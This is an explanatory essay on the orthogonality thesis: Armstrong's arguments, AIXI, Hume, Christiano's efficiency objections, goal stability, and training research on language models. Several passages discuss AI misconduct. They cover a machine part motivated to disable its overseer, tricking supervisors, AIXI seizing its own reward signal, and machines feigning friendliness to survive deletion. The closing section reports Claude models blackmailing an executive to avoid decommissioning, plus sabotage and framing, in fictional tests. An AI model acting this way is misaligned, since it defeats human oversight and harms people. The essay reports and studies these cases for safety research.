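Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. Unlike Yudkowsky, he allows impossible goals, because a mind can try to disprove a basic rule of logic even though it will fail.

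Armstrong posted an earlier draft online under the title *General purpose intelligence*. He was writing for philosophers who assumed that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality, and he would count the paper a success if it forced them to argue for this. In the draft he claimed that people who could build human-level AI could build it "with any goal", which he weakened to "with an extremely broad spectrum of goals" in the published version. He adds there that his results make the thesis more likely for machines people could build but do not prove it.

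He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A cook who makes ice cream every day for wages also fits this definition. The definition therefore does not distinguish final goals, which the orthogonality thesis is about, from instrumental ones.

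### Minds in theory and in the physical world

Armstrong first looks for agents that could have any goal, given unlimited computing power. His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, which would work with any reward signal connected to it. The draft had said that AIXI would work with any utility function, which is too broad because AIXI pursues only rewards. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the consequences of every action and advises an obedient agent inside.

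Neither could exist, so he asks what such a being would do if it had some goal, G, and had to design a machine that *could* exist in our world. It would use its vast intelligence to design the machine that pursued G most effectively. If it succeeded, an efficient machine with goal G would be physically possible.

But the dispute is about whether the designer would succeed. Even unlimited intelligence cannot design something that physics or mathematics rules out. If no efficient mind could want G for its own sake, the designer would have to settle for an inefficient machine that did, or an efficient one that wanted something else and worked towards G for a reward. The thought experiment makes the claim vivid but adds little evidence for it.

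Armstrong next lists what a person who denies the thesis must accept. There must be some goal G that no efficient real-world machine could have. An unlimited designer could not build a machine with that goal, and neither could a rich human society with a million years to try, or any alien society. No system of rewards could train such a machine, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a rich society determined to achieve G would be unable to do so. Armstrong acknowledges that the other six claims follow from the first, so the list amounts to a single difficulty for the denier.

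He finds the claim about a determined society especially hard to reconcile with human nature. But his definition of a goal makes the denier's position look weaker than it is. People would certainly count grains of sand if a powerful enemy threatened to destroy them otherwise. A denier can accept this and still doubt that a brilliant mind could want to count sand for its own sake.

### Human-level machines

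Armstrong's second step concerns machines about as capable as people. If engineers build one with a separate utility function, they can replace that function with another, so the thesis is trivially true for that machine. He accepts that many systems, including neural networks and humans, have no separate utility function, so he looks for arguments that don't require one.

The best of these arguments starts from how much human goals vary. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If engineers could copy a human brain in software, they could run a machine with any goal that a person has ever had, however strange. He suggests going further, by rewarding a digital saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He calls the last idea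 more speculative. It assumes that an engineer could edit a person's goals without damaging the rest of the mind.

The copying argument is hard to reject for anyone who accepts that brains are physical. It shows that ordinary human intelligence can serve nearly any purpose people have had. Armstrong extends it to exceptional intelligence with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, one of his few examples of real evil. These cases are evidence against the idea that goodness increases steadily with intelligence among humans, but they can't rule out a threshold above the human range beyond which minds would become good.

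Armstrong also notes that people's instrumental goals vary far more than their final ones. A person held at gunpoint might put great effort into filing papers or pushing buttons in a certain order, with no change in their intelligence. He proposes building the gunman and the hostage into one machine, in which a simple part measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the clever part if progress is poor. The whole machine would look from outside as if it wanted G, but the clever part would want only to survive and would have a strong reason to disable the simple part. Armstrong expects that a humanlike hostage would quickly adopt the goal as its own, as some real hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

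His remaining suggestions are cruder. Engineers could introduce random errors into a machine and then restore its intelligence by artificial evolution, build an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans, or merge two agents that negotiate a combined goal. He concludes that people could almost certainly give a human-level machine any goal that a human can understand. His evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that people could make such a machine behave as though it had that goal.

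### Superintelligences that people could build

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third step. The process people use to reach superintelligence, such as a series of machines that each design a better one, might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two rival claims. "Incompleteness" is the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence people could design. "Convergence" is the claim that all such machines end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range of human motives.

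He first argues against convergence. He writes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings would adopt the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would perform the same task. He repeats an online commentator's joking question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The example counts against the idea that skill at one task produces morality, but it is weak evidence about a machine that understands people, because a chess computer never has to think about hunger.

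Armstrong's better argument is that designers would resist convergence. An immoral designer who suspected that very intelligent machines turned moral would do everything it could to prevent this. Convergence would have to happen despite the efforts of designers with almost every kind of goal, including those who expected it. Armstrong anticipates the reply that designers often fail to get what they want, and asks why their failures should lead to a few goals instead of many different ones. He admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, because some goals may be unreachable even if most are not.

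His next argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent machine whose only function is to answer questions accurately. If somebody connected one to a human-level AI with goal G, that AI could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligence with goal G. The argument is that predicting consequences is a general skill that any superintelligence must have, so anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why the skill would stop working when somebody used it for a different purpose. Their best answer is probably that the skill would still work, but that every superintelligence would have its own goals and would refuse to help with a bad one. Even if the Oracle did help, the human-level AI would still have to think of good questions, which is hard.

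Two of his other proposals involve controlling a machine instead of choosing its goal. A large committee of human-level AIs might supervise a superintelligence, although Armstrong says this fails if the superintelligence could trick any committee. Or people might promise a kind machine a great reward for serving G for one day, switch it off that evening, and repeat the process with a fresh copy the next morning.

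He ends by listing what a denier must believe about superintelligence:

1. Some agents that are able to build a superintelligence cannot build one that shares their own goal, although such a machine could exist.
2. That goal cannot arise by accident either, and mistakes do not greatly widen the range of goals.
3. Nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning skills to another use.
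4. A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. People can create a program that does certain things if it will keep running, but not one that does the same things if they will switch it off afterwards.
6. Every AI comes to care for its own sake about things in the real world, so nobody can buy its help with rewards inside a game.
7. No trick for constraining its goals will ever work.

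Someone can deny the thesis without rejecting every item on this list. They may hold that no superintelligence could have cruelty as a final goal, and still accept that people could trick a kind one into a day of cruel work. The last five items concern how to get a machine to behave in a certain way, and they count against convergence only under Armstrong's loose definition of a goal, though behaviour may matter most to anyone worried about what a machine might do. The first two items bear directly on final goals, and they support the more modest conclusion that a believer in convergence has to describe some mechanism that would overcome both deliberate effort and accident.

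### The size of the space of minds

Bostrom's comparison of Arendt and Hill suggests a general argument, which Yudkowsky states with numbers on Arbital. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number about 301,000 digits long. Any one of them could describe a mind with a certain property, and a single such mind is enough to show that *some* mind has the property and to refute the claim that *no* mind does.

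The argument from the number of possible minds is a good corrective for people who picture AI as a single new kind of person. But it is poor evidence for the weak form of the thesis, because the number of candidates doesn't matter if something rules them all out. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than two, but none of them is prime, because they are all divisible by two. People who believe in moral convergence think something similar connects high intelligence with good goals, and the number of possible minds can't refute that.

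### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw on different ideas from Hume. Bostrom uses Hume's theory that belief cannot motivate without desire. Yudkowsky uses Hume's observation that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Herbert Simon had earlier relied on the same distinction when he argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone.

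Yudkowsky's argument relies on a weaker claim than Hume's. It requires only that people can settle some questions of fact without making value judgements, and that "How many paperclips will this action produce?" is one of them. A paperclip maximiser could choose its actions by answering only such questions. It would work out which action leads to the most paperclips and perform it, without considering whether paperclips are good. On this view the machine does not disagree with people about ethics, because it calculates nothing about ethics when it chooses what to do.

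*Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more concrete version. A woman who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family may find them dull, but she can still work out how to make a great many. In another mind, the same calculations could directly control action. That mind would make cubes just as skillfully, without needing a family to feed. It might also pass a written ethics exam, since it could predict the right answers without using them to decide what to do.

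This is the best short argument for the weak form, because it starts from an ability that everyone accepts and changes only what the ability is used for. It assumes that the calculations can be separated from the motives that originally guided them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory already assumes this separation by treating an agent's knowledge and its utilities as independent variables, whereas what an animal learns depends on what it needs. Yudkowsky partly agrees on Arbital. An efficient agent has to rank which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and facts alone can't determine that ranking. His solution is instrumental convergence, in which a machine that wanted only cubes would still study physics because physics would help it make them.

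*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay on the website LessWrong, raises a related objection. It argues that an agent with any goal must value some steps above others, and must decide, for instance, whether a large gain in paperclips justifies a small risk of losing them all. The essay calls this a form of moral reasoning, but concedes that the agent can leave its final goal unquestioned. The reasoning is therefore moral only in the sense that it ranks things, and would not make a paperclip maximiser any kinder to people.

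### AIXI

A working design with a slot for the goal would be better evidence than any argument about what might be separable. AIXI comes close, although only on paper. Hutter's theory divides time into cycles. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. It chooses by this rule, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains term by term:

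aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be generating the agent's world. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly these observations and rewards from the first cycle on. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the final cycle, *m*. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what might happen and assumes it will choose well at each later step. "Arg max" picks out the action with the highest result.

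Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. It has one action left and can pull either of two levers. Under the short program, the left lever gives a reward of 5 and the right lever gives 3. Under the long program, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the left lever and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one.

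The formula does not specify what the rewards are for. An engineer could connect them to a count of paperclips or a count of healthy children, and AIXI would learn which from experience. It would learn some reward rules faster than others because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it initially treats simple rules as exponentially more likely than complicated ones, just as it does with simple worlds.

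Nobody can run AIXI, because the last sum covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will run forever without producing the required output. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* therefore describes the approach as practically infeasible but useful as a yardstick for other systems. AIXI-tl is computable because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it is far too slow to use, since there are more programs of up to 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Much rougher approximations can run. Hutter (2012) reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that one learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

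AIXI is also "the best possible agent" only in a limited sense. It gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, but other agents can do better in particular worlds. The average depends on how AIXI weights these worlds at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes results showing that some choices of weights are so bad that AIXI never learns to act optimally. It can keep behaving in one way, as long as this gets a reasonably high reward, because it expects anything else to be worse.

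The restriction to rewards is more of a problem for orthogonality. An AIXI whose rewards come from a paperclip counter has reward as its final goal, not paperclips. If it found a way to send itself the reward signal directly, it would no longer have a reason to make paperclips. Changing the source of the rewards changes what AIXI has to do to get them, but not its final goal. AIXI is more like the woman who sells titanium cubes than the mind that simply makes them.

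Some researchers would consider this a minor restriction. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals can be well understood as maximising a total of some received signal. Others have tried to remove the restriction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward total with a broad class of utility functions and defines optimal behaviour for AIXI-like agents that use them. These functions score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This allows many more final goals, but the agent's utility still does not depend directly on paperclips it will never observe.

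Even so, AIXI and its relatives refute the claim that any mind, however able, must want to be good. Nothing in the formula would lead AIXI to give up reward for morality. Someone who rejects the thesis can still claim that all *physically possible* minds must converge. On Arbital, Yudkowsky replies that this requires believing that engineers can simplify the unlimited designs into practical ones for some goals and not others, and he knows of no reason to expect that. But no one has proved that the simplification works equally well for every goal.

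### Would the same arguments show that 2 + 2 = 5?

An argument proves too much if it would also establish something absurd. Arbital applies this test to orthogonality by asking whether the same reasoning would show that brilliant minds could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Some possible mind probably does believe this, but we would expect it to be weak or damaged. If an argument for paperclip maximisers works just as well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, it doesn't show that paperclip maximisers could be intelligent.

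The argument from the size of the space of minds fails. Some of the minds among 2^1,000,000 descriptions presumably get a given sum wrong, but counting them doesn't show what they are able to do.

One simple version of Hume's argument also fails, because it applies equally well to arithmetic. In this version, something inside a mind causes it to prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, and a mind with different causes inside it could have the opposite preference. But something inside a mind also causes it to answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2, and a different mechanism could make it answer "5".

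The richer version still holds because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, while unusual preferences need not. A host who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will put out two chairs and then two more for five guests, leaving one without a seat. A host who wants his guests to be uncomfortable can count the chairs correctly and remove one on purpose. The argument about titanium cubes holds for the same reason. Using a calculation for a new purpose doesn't change its answers, but a false rule of arithmetic would make the calculation itself wrong.

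The argument from AIXI also shows that an agent's goals can vary without implying that its beliefs about arithmetic can. An engineer can change what earns reward in AIXI's formula without weakening the agent's predictions, but the formula has no input for the answer to 2 + 2. The same distinction holds for instrumental convergence, since an agent that wants paperclips has as much reason to do good science as one that wants happy people, and bad arithmetic would hamper both. The argument that agents protect their present goals keeps this distinction only if it is stated carefully, because a loose version would imply that they also protect their mistaken beliefs.

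Even if a machine passes the test, a moral realist may say that wanting only paperclips is an error comparable to getting a sum wrong. But the realist should then be able to show how the error harms the machine's predictions or plans. If it harms neither, the machine would be mistaken but no less capable.

### Whether the thesis is too weak to matter

Most recent critics complain that people defend a modest claim, that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and then use a much bolder one. They do not deny the modest claim. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis "trivial, false, or unintelligible". She thinks it is trivial if it concerns which minds are possible, and false if it concerns how probable each pairing of intelligence and goal is. The LessWrong post *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* responds to her charge.

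The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. If people eventually built a thousand superintelligences and 999 were kind, a single one that made paperclips would be enough to make the thesis true of that goal. The thesis would be equally true if the numbers were reversed. Someone who was certain that intelligence guarantees goodness has to change their mind when they accept the thesis, but someone who already gave bad outcomes a 5% chance learns almost nothing from it.

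The original papers made it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. Armstrong says that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about engineering, which neither the thesis nor the arguments for the thesis support.

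One reply from defenders is that the thesis is supposed to be obvious. *If Anyone Builds It* uses it to answer people who feel that a superintelligence would be too clever to pursue something pointless, and adds that the thesis does not address how easy any goal is to instil. Armstrong had similarly told designers that it mattered to them mainly as a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. On this account, critics are right that the thesis is too weak to predict disaster, but mistaken in thinking it was meant to.

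A second reply is that intelligent people have denied the thesis, so it is not trivial in the sense of being empty. The post answering Belrose cites Yudkowsky's youthful argument that humanity should hurry to build a superintelligence, which would then find the meaning of life and act on it. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. Commenters beneath the post point out, however, that nobody needs the thesis to reject the young Yudkowsky's argument. One adds that the thesis could even encourage haste, because if an AI can have any goal, builders "just" need to choose a good one.

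Third, the thesis was only ever one premise among several. *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* places it in an argument that begins with instrumental convergence and ends in catastrophe. The argument needs other premises to make catastrophe likely, and the paper finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general proof that most goals lead to seeking power. This reply defends the thesis by giving it a small role, so anyone who predicts disaster still has to support most of the argument.

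*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, shows that the disagreement has moved from whether strange minds are possible to whether their goals would last. It accepts that such minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It also accepts the paperclip maximiser as an illustration of the latter point, but objects that the example encourages readers to assume that a silly goal would survive while a mind reflects on itself and competes with others.

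A commenter on the Belrose post makes a similar criticism, that the arguments showing fixed goals are possible also show that minds could have goals that drift, goals that people can correct from outside, or no goals at all. Anyone who concludes from the thesis that builders must get a machine's goal right the first time is therefore also assuming that the machine will have a goal and that the goal will last.

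## Whether every goal is equally easy to hold, keep and train

A brilliant paperclip maximiser might be possible but think less efficiently than a mind with another goal, or soon stop wanting paperclips. Either of these limitations, if true, would refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak form. For years researchers could explore them only with imaginary agents. Now they can also train particular motives into language models and see what else changes, although they learn more from this about implementation dependence than about the strong form.

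### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the cost of a goal

Readers of the Arbital page on the thesis could vote on its likelihood. In the comments, Paul Christiano said the voters' confidence surprised him, and he objected in particular to the figure of 99%. If "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a stupid search running on an unlimited computer, the thesis is fairly easy to defend. If the agents have to use their resources efficiently, he thought 99% was "clearly crazy".

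Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't said 99% lightly, and he worried that they were discussing different claims. They partly were, because Yudkowsky would settle for 95% efficiency and Christiano's standard was stricter. But this doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since Christiano would have said at most "very likely" even if 50% efficiency were enough.

Christiano suggested several ways orthogonality might fail, though he was not defending moral convergence. He thought most of them would be bad news, because an efficient mind was more likely to be unable to hold human values than to be unable to want paperclips.

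A powerful mind may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the mind's overall goal, much as a department in a company may become good at winning budgets. Suppressing these processes would take constant effort. A system whose only goal was to expand its influence could put less effort into this and let competition among the processes shape its character.

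Another possibility is that the most useful learning algorithms naturally pursue sensory signals, such as AIXI's rewards, and that a system has to spend a fixed fraction of its resources to redirect those algorithms towards anything in the outside world. This penalty would never shrink, however sophisticated the system became.

Complicated goals might also be harder to hold than simple ones because they take more storage. Suppose each part of a system can use only a billionth of its storage for the goal. If the goal takes a million bits to write down, a part needs at least a million billion bits of storage to hold a full copy. A goal of a hundred bits could fit in parts ten thousand times smaller. The system could shorten a complicated goal by storing a pointer to it, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

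Christiano offered these as guesses and thought it mattered more that nobody really knew how such minds would work. The only argument for orthogonality he found robust was the one from agents with unlimited computing power, which doesn't address efficiency. These gaps are a good reason to be less than 99% sure of the strong form, but they aren't evidence that any particular goal carries a penalty.

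He also estimated how much a small penalty would matter. He imagined two AI projects, of which the more productive takes over the world. Their productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two, and one of them also has a 5% handicap because of its goal. On a logarithmic scale the handicap is ln 0.95, or about −0.051. Each project's luck has a standard deviation of ln 2, about 0.693, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, about 0.980. The handicapped project's chance of being ahead is therefore

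P(ahead) = Φ(−0.051 ÷ 0.980) ≈ Φ(−0.052) ≈ 48%

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The handicap costs the project about two percentage points compared with an even contest. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive as its rival would be ahead 24% of the time, and one a tenth as productive about 1% of the time.

Christiano called a small loss of this kind "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". After allowing for his other views, he put the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and he hoped that even slight coordination between countries or companies would avoid it. The result depends heavily on how much luck matters. If projects typically varied by only 10%, the one with the 5% handicap would be ahead about 35% of the time. More competitors would increase the handicap's effect, as would a longer race in which luck averaged out.

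He was more worried about careless estimates, such as an argument that a safe way of building AI was 10% as effective as a dangerous one when the true figure was 0.0001%. He preferred the stricter standard partly because it would discourage people from accepting such arguments too easily.

### Whether a mind would keep its goal

A goal that is easy to pursue might still be hard to keep. Bostrom and Omohundro argue for reflective stability, meaning that an agent would try to keep its current goals. Arbital illustrates their argument with an imaginary pill that would make Gandhi want to kill. He refuses it because he judges his future self by the values he has now.

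The argument applies to goals but not to beliefs. A mind that thinks the sky is green might also expect a future self that thinks it is blue to be mistaken. But if it accepts that the sky might be blue, it has a reason to look and to change its mind if it sees blue. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, because it wouldn't expect that to produce more of them.

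However, the Gandhi argument shows only that a mind would try to keep its goal. A sceptic in the Arbital comments pointed out that a mind might have to stay weak to keep its goal, and gave circular preferences as an example. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny each time it swaps a fruit for one it prefers. After three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. As long as it keeps these preferences, anyone can take more of its money by repeating the swaps.

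A defender of the thesis replied that nothing important changes if orthogonality covers only agents without circular preferences, since a paperclip maximiser and a friendly machine should both still be possible. That answers the example of circular preferences, but the sceptic's larger worry was that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out other goals too, and nobody can answer that in advance.

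Researchers have tried to design "tiling agents", which keep their goals while building or becoming more capable successors. According to Arbital, the latest work as of early 2017 described agents that could reason about themselves, remain stable and cope with uncertainty about mathematics. A designer could give them any utility function. But their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size 5 took 2^(2^5) steps, about 4 billion, one of size 6 would take 2^(2^6), about 18 billion billion. The designs are evidence that kind goals are in principle no easier or harder to keep stable than cruel ones, but they do not resolve Christiano's doubts about efficiency.

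### When an agent gains by changing its goal

Gandhi considers only what the pill would make him do. If others could see him take it, they might treat him differently, and an agent might sometimes welcome that. Miller and colleagues built their counterexample to the orthogonality thesis on this possibility.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 1,000 clips if Alice lends it her factory and only 300 if she doesn't. It promises to repay her afterwards with enough steel for 200 clips. But once it has used the factory, it will have more clips if it keeps the steel. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine makes 300. If she could see it rewrite itself to hate breaking promises, she would lend the factory, and the machine would still have 800 clips after repaying her. A machine that wants only to maximise paperclips would therefore have a reason to change its own goal.

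Three conditions usually have to hold. The change must leave the agent better off by its old goal, the agent must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of the change. An agent could also change its goal to bargain or to deter blackmail. If it visibly came to hate getting less than $80 when splitting $100, the other side might give it $80. If both sides did this, neither would get anything. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, in the hope that its enemies would make lots of them to spite it.

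A machine can change its goal in steps that each look sensible and reach an outcome that is terrible by its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they accept, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that was bad by its first goal, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

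How far an agent changes its goals depends on its rivals. An agent much more powerful than everything around it has no need to change, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies there. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would make some changes. The most extreme case is a crowd of equally advanced machines with barely enough resources to survive. If allies prefer a machine that puts 51% of its concern into being a good ally over one that puts in 50%, each machine has to put in more than the others. Eventually the survivors may all have nearly the same goal, with very little concern left for anything else, such as making paperclips. They could agree to limit this competition, but each would fear that the others would cheat.

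According to the paper, these cases refute only its own strong thesis, which covers every environment. They also count somewhat against Yudkowsky's strong form, because in a crowded world an agent that already valued being a good ally would have less to give up than one that valued paperclips. But a machine devoted to human welfare would face the same pressure as a paperclip maximiser, so the argument does not support moral convergence.

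Agents may also have other ways to earn trust. The machine could give the steel to a third party before using Alice's factory, which would make its promise believable without changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues also consider a reputation for honesty, but think the gain from cheating would sometimes be too tempting. Their counterexample works best where no such arrangement is available.

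### The price of being able to switch goals

Gandhi, the tiling agents and the paperclip maximiser that meets Alice each have a goal that someone can describe separately from the rest of the mind. In his blog post *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge (2023) objected that efficient AI systems often don't work this way. In a fully separated system, such as the reservoir planner, an engineer can replace the goal and keep everything else.

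Planning from scratch takes a lot of computation. With five options at each move, Bostrom's RatioBot would have to check almost ten million sequences to plan ten moves ahead. Many systems avoid this through model-free reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error how to act without simulating the consequences each time. A courier who drives from the depot to the hospital every day can similarly remember the turns instead of planning the route, which saves effort until the dispatcher sends the courier somewhere else.

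A system trained in this way may therefore have learned a policy that is excellent for one reward and very bad for another. If it was trained entirely on a single reward, it may also have ignored facts that didn't affect that reward, and it can't recover them later. Millidge argued that keeping a system able to pursue any goal is inefficient because it has to learn things that only other goals require. He expected real systems, like human brains, to fall between full separation and full specialisation.

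The best reply is that a second courier could learn the route to the airport just as easily. Specialising makes an agent's goal hard to change without making any particular goal hard to have. In a later version of *Orthogonality is expensive*, posted on LessWrong, Millidge distinguished orthogonality "in design", the claim that people could build an AI with any goal, from orthogonality "at runtime", the ability of one AI to switch between goals while running. He said he was discussing only orthogonality at runtime. When a commenter objected that the thesis had always been about design, he called this a fair point and wondered whether "well factoredness" would be a better name for his subject.

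So Millidge's argument doesn't refute the strong form, which concerns an agent designed for its goal from the start. It does count against an idea people often attach to the thesis, that a builder first makes an intelligence and then inserts a goal. Another commenter on the LessWrong version added that large models trained on human text are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that text, which covers most goals people might have. If that's right, the models might need extra training to pursue a goal that nobody has written about.

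In a discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that a machine might have to give up some of its initial goal to become more intelligent, or that only machines with certain goals would manage to improve themselves. For example, if people deleted every system that misbehaved, the survivors might tend to be friendly. The participant recognised that this would work only if the systems didn't deceive people. Otherwise, deletion would also favour machines that only looked friendly.

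### Obliqueness

In 2024, Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, proposed a position between orthogonality and moral convergence. Referring to Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals, she used "diagonal" for the view that all goals approach a single point as intelligence increases. Her own "obliqueness" thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's goals without making all minds agree. She doesn't claim that these changes would make a machine kind. She guessed that the truth was nearly diagonal, about three degrees off, but said it was unclear what the number measured.

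One of Taylor's arguments is that more intelligent minds adopt more accurate concepts, and that fitting an old goal to the new concepts usually distorts it somewhat. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. It can't carry on as before, and its old goal doesn't specify a replacement. The sceptic on Arbital raised a milder case, asking whether a paperclip maximiser would become more relaxed about what counts as a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can also hold paper together.

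Taylor next argues that beliefs and values can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She gives taking her umbrella a utility of 6 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home a utility of 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so she takes it. Her brother thinks the chance of rain is 80%, but he gives each outcome in the rain only a quarter of the utility she does. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 2 and leaving it 1.6, so he takes it too. His expected utilities will be two-fifths of hers whatever utilities she starts with, so the two will always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it is hard to be sure that it doesn't also change values. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, since a defender of orthogonality can say that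 a mind's starting beliefs are as free to vary as its values.

Taylor also points out that people who think hard about ethics often revise their views to make them more consistent. For instance, someone may come to accept that two identical situations deserve the same treatment, even though this felt wrong at first. She sees no obvious way to describe this as a mind learning new facts while its values stay fixed. Her account is a reasonable description of humans, but it applies less to a machine whose designers gave it a precise goal, because people who reflect may partly be working out what they valued in the first place.

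The best general reply is that Yudkowsky's strong form concerns a mind designed from scratch by someone with a deep understanding of intelligence. Such a designer could choose a goal in terms likely to survive new discoveries, or specify how to translate it. One person who discussed the essay with Taylor suggested that a general procedure might exist for carrying values from any set of concepts to another, and thought that researchers' failure to find one was weak evidence that none exists. Taylor had worked on the problem herself and doubted that it had a satisfactory solution. If she is right, some goals are harder to keep than others, which would refute the strong form.

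### What changes along with a trained behaviour

Researchers can use language models to test whether motives are independent of one another. A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If a model's traits were independent, fine-tuning on a narrow task would change how it did that task and little else.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes much more than its behavior on that task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes misaligned across a broad range of questions after narrow fine-tuning. For example, an assistant trained to give careless advice about money might also start giving cruel answers about marriage. The effect is uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others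 well.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of this unevenness. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task to see whether a model could learn it equally well without the broader damage, but found no strong examples. They also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted the activations in partly similar directions for the training questions and the test questions. This suggests that the broad effect depends on links already present in the model, which the narrow task activates or strengthens.

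Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure in the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, a model working as an agent sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect itself or its assigned goal. In one test, it learned that an executive was about to decommission it and that he was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, reasoning that they couldn't do their job of serving American interests if they were switched off. Self-preservation of this kind is an instrumental goal that Bostrom and Omohundro described.

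The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
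| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

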